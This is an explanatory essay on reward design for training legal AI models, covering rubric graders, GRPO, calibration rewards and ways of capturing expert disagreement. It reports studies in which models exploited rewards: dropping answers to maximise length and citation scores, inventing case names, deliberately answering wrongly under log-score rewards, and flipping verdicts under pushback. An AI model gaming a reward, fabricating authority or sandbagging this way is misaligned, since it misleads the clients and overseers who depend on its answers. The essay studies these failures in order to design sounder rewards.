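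The scores could also serve as a reward, but one of the published examples suggests a risk. An answer about payment terms makes two assertions that the grader tags as correct, omits one point about late payment, and mentions that an order form may set different terms, which the grader tags as irrelevant. Precision, the share of the factually correct assertions that are relevant, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the needed points that the answer includes, is also 2/3. The relevance score, F1, combines the two and is 0.67. Deleting the sentence about the order form would raise precision to 1 and the score to 0.80. A model trained on this score would learn to drop an exception that a careful lawyer might well want to keep.

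On Robin AI's own contract questions, the relevance scores had a correlation of 0.37 with lawyers' marks. That was the highest correlation among the methods Enguehard and colleagues compared, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the marks. The scores may be good enough for choosing which answers need a second look, but using them as a training reward would leave a lot of room for errors.

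### A rubric for a disputed clause

Suppose a lease allows the landlord to enter without notice. One line of cases holds such clauses void because a tenant cannot sign away the right to notice, and another enforces them. A developer writes a rubric with three criteria and uses it to mark two answers.

The first answer concludes that the clause is void and cites only supporting cases. The second explains both lines of cases, concludes that a court would probably enforce the clause, and names the strongest case against that conclusion.

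| Criterion | Points available | One-sided answer | Two-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets out both lines of authority | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Concludes that the clause is void | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The one-sided answer scores one point higher. If the developer replaces the last criterion with "reaches a conclusion and names the strongest authority against it", the one-sided answer drops to 3 and the two-sided answer rises to 10.

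GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a one-point gap can strongly affect training. If four responses in a group score 7 and four score 6, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With the new criterion, the first four score 3 and the other four score 10. The standard deviation is now 3.5 and the advantages are −1 and +1, so training pushes equally hard in the opposite direction.

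Under the first rubric, an answer that sets out both lines of authority and then concludes that the clause is void gets all 10 points, so with enough training the model should learn to write such answers. Its memos would look balanced but always reach the developer's conclusion. A client might find this bias harder to notice than in a plainly one-sided memo.

The second rubric is better for this question, but its author still decided what counts as dissent. The phrase "both lines of authority" implies there are only two. If a few courts enforce such clauses only against commercial tenants, an answer can leave out this third view and still get full marks. Rewards for covering several viewpoints also require someone to decide which viewpoints count.

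The author must also name the strongest opposing case or let the grader choose it. A settled question may have no serious opposing case, and a model could then earn the last 4 points by exaggerating a weak one. Adding "if there is one" to the criterion would help, provided the grader can tell whether a serious opposing case exists.

### When the reward doesn't require an answer

A rubric that leaves out the conclusion doesn't favor either side, but a model can earn its points without answering the question. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks, using a reward that counted only citations, legal vocabulary and length. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

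| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among responses with an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average number of legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model answered too few questions after training for these results to show whether its legal ability changed. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.556 to 0.657, but it answered only about 35 after training, and the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.79. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

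The model may not have learned to avoid answering, either. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and by the end of training they averaged exactly 256. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Many responses may have run out of space before reaching the answer, which was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that testing the model with a higher limit would settle it. They also trained the model only once.

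They offer a proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, vocabulary and length with or without an answer at the end. On that assumption, adding "Answer: Yes" to a long response doesn't change its reward, so a model that never answers only ties for best. It scores strictly higher only than a model that sometimes gives short answers. The proof therefore shows only that the reward gives no incentive to answer, which is still a serious fault in a reward for legal advice.

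Adding correctness to the reward would help if correctness had enough weight. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on their reward, while responses later in training average about 1.0. A correct answer would have to earn more than about 2 points for a short response to outscore them. They also suggest a penalty for not answering, which needs no answer key, so it would suit disputed questions. Asking for the answer first would keep the length limit from cutting it off.

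No developer would knowingly use this reward on its own, but many mark schemes include criteria such as "cites relevant authority" and "uses precise legal language", which a careless grader may judge by appearance. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form, though only a search of a case database can establish whether a cited case exists. One of the names, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

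### How closely model graders match experts

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment as part of their exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write judgments for this exam, and the official examining committee marked them. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

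| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o differed most on the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The committee gave each of the three judgments 0, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The committee found that the models had cited provisions that don't exist and misapplied real ones. Its members said GPT-4.1's judgment looked legitimate until one read it carefully.

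Generous marks matter less in training than they seem to, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. If these three judgments were one group, the committee's marks would give advantages of 0.97, 0.40 and −1.38, and GPT-4o's would give 0.16, 1.14 and −1.30. Both sets of marks would push the model away from the Polish model's judgment, but GPT-4o's would favour the wrong one of the other two. Responses from a single model usually differ less than these did, so a grader that puts an 8 and a 37 within three points of each other would probably rank such responses mostly by chance. GPT-4o's mark of 28 out of 30 also leaves only two points to reward a judgment that gets the provisions right.

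Karp and colleagues tested one exam case with three answers, and their grader, GPT-4o, was already an older model. More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to old graders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites JudgmentBench, a 2026 legal benchmark. Scores from the benchmark's rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Asking which of two answers was better gave a correlation of 0.908.

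This result favours comparisons. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that a rubric's criteria can miss what experts value, even if the grader applies each one correctly.

The Korean study is more encouraging, with GPT and Gemini graders reaching alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, although the smallest Gemma model reached only 0.20. The grading tasks may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' graders checked whether a response mentioned a particular issue and reached a particular conclusion, while GPT-4o had to score a whole judgment out of 30 for its use of the law. Lee and colleagues' graders also agreed less with one another when asked for one overall mark instead, even when given the full court judgment.

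Even with narrow questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was still too generous. It often accepted a legal concept that was similar to the one in the rubric but different in law, and it rarely rejected a correct one. Over thousands of training steps, a model could learn to produce such near misses.

### Better criteria and more careful grading

Supporters of rubrics can fairly reply that many of these errors are avoidable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria into those that a program can check and those that need judgment. For the first kind, a language model only extracts a value from the response, and a program compares it with the expected value. The model never sees the expected value, so it can't copy that value by mistake.

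They tested this on questions about images. Across three training sets, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with RLVR. They also wrote responses designed to fool the grader. On these, the grader wrongly gave credit for 18.0% of the criteria, compared with 21.2% without the checking program and 22.4% when the extracting model was given the expected values. An 18% error rate is still high for a reward, because training favors responses that exploit the grader's errors.

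In law, a program could check whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation appears in it and whether a deadline is right. This would remove the reward for inventing a case such as *Boxx v. Long*. A model would still need to judge whether an answer presents the opposing cases fairly.

Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion, so that good style can't make up for a serious error. This rule would be sensible for a criterion such as "cites no invented cases". But if the lease rubric listed "concludes that the clause is void" as essential, the two-sided answer would fall from 6 points to 0, so the rule can also make a disputed criterion more harmful.

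Another reply is to have experts write the rubrics, or at least to base them on experts' judgments. The evidence for this is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. They also cite a test in which poor rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, so a bad rubric can be worse than none. But in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, human rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, which may already have supplied most of the expertise.

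Expert time is also expensive, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to use less of it. The researchers, mainly from the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria for a grading model. Before training, they checked the grading model's scores against expert grades they had set aside.

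One study combined a rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. The rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a binary reward, so GRPO could learn from far more questions. Search performance improved by up to about 6%. In law, the additional usable groups would include disputed questions, so the quality of the rubric's criteria would matter even more.

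The check before training is most worth copying, but it relies on the experts agreeing about which response is better. If the experts who grade the 100 examples all think no-notice clauses are void, a rubric that penalises the other view will pass the check. A developer could add a second check by asking lawyers from both sides to write equally thorough memos on the same clause. If the rubric consistently scores one side's memos higher, it is rewarding the conclusion and needs rewriting before training begins.

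## Rewards for stated confidence and for matching expert opinion

A developer can also keep the answer key and change what the model earns for its confidence. Damani and colleagues call their version of this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = m − (q − m)²,

where m is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the usual binary reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A matching answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

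### Why an accurate confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has probability p of matching the key. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted term is zero when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to match. Damani and colleagues prove both results. The second result matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect calibration score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, nonsense gets a reward of 0, and an honest attempt with any chance of matching gets more on average.

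The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't have this protection. If it replaced the Brier term, a matching answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. A model with a 60% chance of matching that honestly states 60% would have an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. Raising the reward for correctness shrinks the range of questions where this happens but never eliminates it. The theorem extends to any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough.

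### Results on missing evidence and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each trained model on the kind of question it was trained on and on five or six unrelated datasets.

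| Training data and method | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
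| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, which it trained on, and raised it on the other datasets. Training seems to have raised the model's average stated confidence from about 93% to 100%. After training, its Brier scores equaled its error rates (0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets), as they would if it always stated 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than made up for the extra confidence. Accuracy hardly changed on the other datasets, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

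RLCR was within a point of RLVR's accuracy on both training tasks and was far better calibrated. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR with the analysis on HotpotQA (0.07), but not on the other datasets (0.24). This approach also requires running two large models.

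An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's answers could also be inconsistent. When the researchers sampled several answers to one of these questions, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1. A tenant who asked twice might be told with 70% confidence that 18 hours was too short, and then with 60% confidence that it was enough.

The uncertainty in HotpotQA comes from missing paragraphs. In a lease dispute, that is more like nobody knowing when the landlord gave notice than like lawyers disagreeing about what "reasonable" means.

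### When a calibration reward encourages wrong answers

Models do learn to answer wrongly on purpose if the reward allows it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 reward schemes on small models. With a Brier or log score and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, under four schemes that reward correctness.

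| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the last two schemes, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the theory predicts. If a model states its true probability of being correct, p, as its confidence, doubling the Brier penalty makes its expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. With the log score, the expected reward is negative when p is below about 65%. The trained model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

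These thresholds matter more in law than in arithmetic. If lawyers split 60–40 on a question and the key comes from a random lawyer, even a model that knows the law perfectly cannot raise p above 0.6, which is below the log score's threshold. If lawyers split three ways and no view has a majority, doubling the Brier penalty is enough to make not answering the best policy. A developer who prefers the log score can limit how extreme the stated confidence may be and give the score a small weight. Tan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from a log score with a weight of about 0.19.

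They also proved a general condition for a safe reward scheme. The stated confidence that maximizes expected reward must equal the true probability that the answer is correct, and that maximum expected reward must never fall as the probability rises. RLCR meets both requirements. Their analysis assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers, though the algebra requires only a probability that the answer will match.

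Two later methods try to improve on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses points for a gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it loses points for confidence in its reasoning. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on other subjects was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and Qwen3-8B's was 0.17, compared with 0.22. Both models were also slightly more accurate than with RLCR.

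The extra penalty could discourage justified confidence on disputed questions. If the model argues soundly that 18 hours was too short but the answer key gives the other answer, the model loses points for stating confidence in a sound argument. Over many such questions, it would learn to report doubt about its reasoning, even though the uncertainty comes from lawyers weighing the same reasons differently.

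Fan and colleagues noticed that models use only a few round numbers when they write their confidence as text. With an RLCR model's confidences on mathematics, users had only 15 thresholds at which to accept or reject answers. The researchers' method, CREDO, instead calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which gave users 372 thresholds. After training on code, CREDO had a calibration error of 0.12 on mathematics, compared with 0.17 for RLCR.

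### What the confidence means when experts are split

In the earlier example, 60% of lawyers say that 18 hours was too short (answer A) and 40% say it was enough (answer B). RLCR trains the model to state a confidence, q, equal to the chance that its answer matches the answer key, so the meaning of q depends on where the key came from.

| Source of the key | Best answer | Best q | What q tells the tenant |
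|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of all lawyers | A | 1 | Which view is more common |
| One lawyer chosen at random | A | 0.6 | How common that view is |
| The court's ruling | Whichever ruling is likelier | The chance of that ruling | How the case may end |

If the answer key records the majority view and the model knows which view that is, the best stated confidence q is 1. Stating 60% would lower its reward by 0.16 per question. The reward would therefore train the model not to report dissent honestly, and its calibration score would improve.

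When the model is graded against a randomly chosen lawyer's answer, its best reply is A with 60% confidence, for an expected reward of 0.6² = 0.36. Answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16 on average, and answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.20. The model still answers A, as it would under a binary reward, but its stated confidence now matches the split among lawyers.

Real answer keys often come from small panels, which fall between these cases. A majority of seven lawyers drawn from this profession would choose A 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so about 98% of the time, so the best q rises with the size of the panel. A developer can pay for more lawyers per question to get a more dependable record of the majority view. But if the key records only the majority answer, the model's confidence then carries less information about the minority.

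When q is scored against a court's ruling, it becomes a forecast of that ruling. If local judges side with tenants in nine out of ten such cases, a calibrated model will give the tenant a 90% chance of winning, even though four lawyers in ten think those judges are wrong. Conversely, lawyers may agree on the law while an erratic judge makes the outcome hard to predict.

A training set that takes its answers from a mix of exam keys, single annotators and court records will therefore produce a stated confidence q with no fixed meaning. Wording each question to match its source would help. "What will the county court decide?" and "What would most housing lawyers say?" can have different answers and confidences without contradiction.

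Even with the right key, q mixes disagreement among lawyers with gaps in the model's knowledge. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem doesn't separate ignorance from real randomness in the outcome.

The training algorithm can also move q away from its best value, as Bereket and Leskovec found with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* proves more generally that, for forecasting models, the division leaves the best forecast unchanged only if rewards within a group vary equally under every possible outcome. Otherwise it may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift it toward one side. Tan and colleagues also left the division out, and a developer who wants q to settle at 0.6 should probably do the same.

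### Giving several answers at once

A reply of "A, 60%" doesn't include a confidence for B, though a reader can guess it when there are only two possibilities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that the model lists several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of listed answers that are in the key minus the average Brier score over the list. In one medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

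In the lease example, if the key is the answer of a randomly chosen lawyer, the best list is A at 60% and B at 40%. This is the first reward in this section that gives the model a higher score for mentioning the landlord's side.

The answer key can also hold several acceptable answers. If a developer entered both A and B because both are defensible, the model should state 100% confidence in each. These confidences would then mean that a competent lawyer could defend the answer, which is useful, but they would no longer show that one view is more common.

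On diagnosis questions with several plausible conditions each, the new model scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses per list, compared with 0.65 for ordinary RLCR sampled three times. It also used less than half as many tokens. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 27% to 48%. A lawyer who needs one recommendation might not accept the drop in first-answer accuracy seen in diagnosis, and nobody has measured whether it would occur in law.

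### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues, who proved that binary grading never favours abstaining, propose a simpler reform that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The test instructions would give a confidence threshold t, and a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Several exams for people have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT.

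An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula.) Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if it answers and abstains correctly at every threshold.

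Suppose the answer key for the lease question comes from a randomly chosen lawyer, who has a 60% chance of choosing A. At the 75% threshold, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering A has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and the model should say "I don't know". At a 50% threshold, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score is 0.2 and the model should answer A without qualification. If the key is the majority view instead, the model should answer A at both thresholds.

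This rule works well for a question about a stranger's birthday, where "I don't know" is true. On the lease question, it makes a well-informed model sound ignorant. The tenant gets the same answer whether the model has no information about the statute or can cite every case on both sides. In the second case, the tenant will probably look for a better source, though none exists. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but reasonably defend them as an improvement on only right and wrong.

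The RLCR reward is an average of the penalty scheme over many thresholds. Tan and colleagues show that such averaging produces a safe confidence reward. Suppose the developer draws t at random, with probability density proportional to 1 − t, which makes low thresholds more likely, and treats the model as answering whenever its q exceeds t. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one earns −q², which is the RLCR reward. Both methods therefore depend on the same probability of matching the key, and neither can reveal dissent that the key leaves out.

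### Rewarding a prediction of what experts think

The developer can instead ask about the experts: "What share of housing lawyers would say that 18 hours was too short?" This question has a single correct answer, which a survey can find, even if the legal question has two defensible answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict what share of people would prefer one chatbot response to another. The model states a share s and receives a reward of 1 − (s − v)², where v is a single rater's vote, either 1 or 0. The researchers prove that the expected reward is highest when s equals the share in the whole population, even if each question has only one vote.

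On the lease question, predicting 60% scores 0.76 on average, predicting 100% scores 0.60 and predicting 50% scores 0.75. The model therefore loses 0.16 if it ignores the minority, but only 0.01 if it predicts an even split. It needs many questions to learn from a difference as small as 0.01.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to use 50,000 votes. One was to collect ten votes on each of 5,000 questions and train the model to imitate the resulting shares. The other was to collect one vote on each of 50,000 questions and use reinforcement learning. The second plan did better. For Gemma-2-9B, its average squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for imitation and 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned first. The plans differed in both training method and variety of questions, so variety alone may explain the result.

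An average squared error of 0.076 still means that a typical prediction was off by about 28 percentage points. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities with one adjustable number, which takes very little computation, already reduced the error to 0.084. The votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, not from people, so the experiment shows that training with this reward can recover the opinions of a simulated population. Ni and colleagues' earlier finding that small models can learn to predict how human annotators split is better evidence that the approach would work with real people.

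Knowing what share of lawyers hold a position is different from knowing whether the law supports it. On Dworkin's view, a position held by only 40% of lawyers may be correct, but a model trained only to predict opinion isn't rewarded for working out whether it is. A developer would probably want to combine this training with a reward for legal accuracy on settled questions.

### Whole distributions or one vote at a time

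If a developer has several opinions on each question, the target can be the full split of opinions, which researchers call a soft label. For the lease, the soft label would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, while a hard label would be A or B alone. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) supports soft labels by arguing that the spread of annotations estimates the true probabilities far better than any single vote.

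A developer can get the same effect with hard labels by drawing a new vote each time the question comes up in training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the two methods minimise the same expected loss in ordinary supervised training. In the lease example, that loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6.

The test used 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. The score below is the average log loss against the full set of human labels, so lower is better.

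| Training target | Score |
|---|---|
| Soft labels from all votes | 0.510 |
| One vote drawn afresh on each pass | 0.505 |
| The majority's label | 0.728 |

The first two were statistically indistinguishable. The majority label was much worse, but the model's accuracy was only about one point lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

When images had few votes, training on separate votes did better than training on soft labels in every comparison, though each comparison rests on only five training runs. With ten votes per image, cycling through the votes gave 0.537 and the soft label gave 0.579 (lower is better). Soft labels probably did worse because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the split, and a soft label trains the model to match that estimate as if it were exact.

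The score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669 when the researchers kept each drawn vote as the label for 50 passes through the data instead of drawing a new one on each pass. A stored legal answer key keeps one lawyer's vote for the whole of training, and RLVR usually returns to the same questions many times. The experiment used supervised training of a small network on images, which is very different from training a legal chatbot. But once a developer has every lawyer's vote, storing them all and drawing one on each pass takes very little extra work.

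### Reward models that output a distribution

Open-ended legal writing has no fixed answer choices to vote on, so a developer may train a reward model on lawyers' marks. An ordinary reward model gives each memo a single score. Suppose 60% of lawyers would give a firmly pro-tenant memo 9 out of 10 and the rest would give it 3. No lawyer would give it a middling mark, but its average is 6.6, close to that of a memo that every lawyer marks at 6.

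*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes models that predict both a mean and a standard deviation. For the pro-tenant memo, the mean would be 6.6 and the standard deviation about 2.9. The standard deviation indicates disagreement, but a bell curve with these values peaks at 6.6, a mark no lawyer gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that instead predicts a probability for each possible score, so its output can have two peaks.

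A third design starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this many times for one response gives a spread of scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared these spreads with repeated human ratings and found that the spreads had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. They say earlier designs can't represent several peaks, which is true of designs that use a bell curve but too strong for those that give each score its own probability.

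But GRPO needs one reward per response, so the developer has to reduce the distribution to a single number before training. Wang and colleagues normally take the average, which discards the disagreement. They also tested a cautious alternative that lowers a response's reward when its scores are spread out. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the pro-tenant memo to 3.7 and leaves the memo that everyone marked at 6 unchanged.

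The choice determines which memo training favours. The cautious version might teach the model to write fair memos that both sides respect, or vague ones that nobody objects to. A distributional reward model may be more useful before training, to find the questions on which lawyers' marks split into two groups.

### Panel size, cost and who counts as an expert

All of these methods need an estimate of how experts split, and small panels give poor ones. If 60% of a profession favours A, the share in a random panel of seven has a standard error of

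√(0.6 × 0.4 / 7) ≈ 0.185,

or about 18.5 percentage points. Such a panel will favour B 29% of the time. Averaging the votes of a seven-judge Chamber, as in the experiments on the European Court of Human Rights, turns a 4–3 decision into 0.57, but the same bench of opinion could easily have produced 0.43 or 0.71. Judges also discuss a case before they vote, so seven votes carry less information than seven independent opinions.

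Photographs are cheap to label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports about 51 annotators per picture in the standard image collection, which would give a standard error of 7 points for a 60–40 split. Reducing that to 5 points takes 96 annotators. For 1,000 legal questions, that would mean 96,000 answers, or 16,000 hours of lawyers' time at ten minutes per answer.

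A cheaper plan is to collect one vote on each of many training questions, as Li and colleagues did, and save the large panels for testing. A hundred test questions with 50 lawyers each would need 5,000 answers. Votes from language models would cost less still, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that they only partly reproduce patterns of human disagreement and depart from them in ways that vary by model. A developer who used them could be training one model to predict another's votes.

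Even with enough money, someone has to choose which experts to ask, and that choice affects the target. Suppose 90% of lawyers who act for tenants think 18 hours was too short, and 20% of those who act for landlords agree. In a panel of four tenants' lawyers and three landlords' lawyers, 60% will say it was too short, on average. Replacing one tenants' lawyer with a landlords' lawyer lowers the target to 50%, though the law is the same. Someone also has to decide whether to include judges, academics or lawyers from other fields, and each group may read the lease differently.

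One way to reduce this problem is to predict each expert's answer separately and combine the predictions afterwards. *Beyond Consensus* describes models that learn a numerical profile of each annotator along with the text, and can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. With enough data, such a model could show that tenants' lawyers mostly say yes and landlords' lawyers mostly say no, which is more useful to the tenant than a single figure of 60%.

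A vote count also treats mistakes as disagreement. If six lawyers know a filing deadline and a seventh remembers the old one, the panel splits 86% to 14% on a question with one answer. A model rewarded for matching that split will learn to report doubt that no informed lawyer has. Asking the seventh lawyer for a source before recording the vote would catch the mistake.

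## Answers that report reasonable disagreement

A developer who knows exactly how lawyers split still has to decide what the model should tell the tenant. If the model gave only the more common answer, the tenant would have no reason to get a second opinion or prepare for the landlord's best argument.

Judges who consult a chatbot can likewise lose a step they would normally take, which is to compare rival definitions and defend a choice between them in public. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT about *Snell*, an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that the word has several plausible meanings, including changing how land looks and maintaining what grows on it. The chatbot gave a tidy explanation of why the installation could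 be landscaping, or of the opposite answer when the prompt differed.

### Different answers to the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether leading models answer a hard question the same way every time. They took 500 federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They put each question to each model 20 times, using the settings that should make its output least random.

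The party the model favoured changed at least once across repeated runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. If a model favours one party in 14 runs out of 20, two clients who ask it the same question will unknowingly get opposite advice 42% of the time.

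The stable answers may be more worrying. Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times on 447 questions, though the judges had split on every question. Across all its runs, it agreed with the court only 53% of the time, so a client would be wrong to take its consistency as a sign that the law was clear.

Those models are now old, and newer ones repeat their answers more reliably on some tasks. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a study that ran legal prompts 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions but only 17–61% consistent on complex tasks that required applying the law to new facts, though the latter measure required the reasoning to match as well as the conclusion. When *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeated questions about contracts, Gemini 3.5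 Flash changed its answer in 6 of 90 repeat comparisons under one set-up and 9 of 90 under another. On general grading tasks, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a test-retest reliability of about 0.98 on both an easier and a harder benchmark.

Newer models are still easy to talk out of an answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asked nine frontier models for verdicts on matters such as toxicity and political answers, then challenged those verdicts. The models reversed themselves 25–71% of the time under simple scripted pushback, and 62–91% of the time when another model argued with them. On balance, the changes nearly always made the verdicts worse. The study didn't cover law, but a landlord and a tenant who each argued with the same chatbot might both get the answer they wanted.

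### Different answers to a reworded question

Newsom consulted a chatbot because it has trained on an enormous amount of ordinary English and might know how people use a word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 short insurance disputes. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, wording the question in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no", another ended "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was not covered.

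Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes under nine wordings. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under every wording, and five of those were GPT-4's. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as one asking whether they disagree that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

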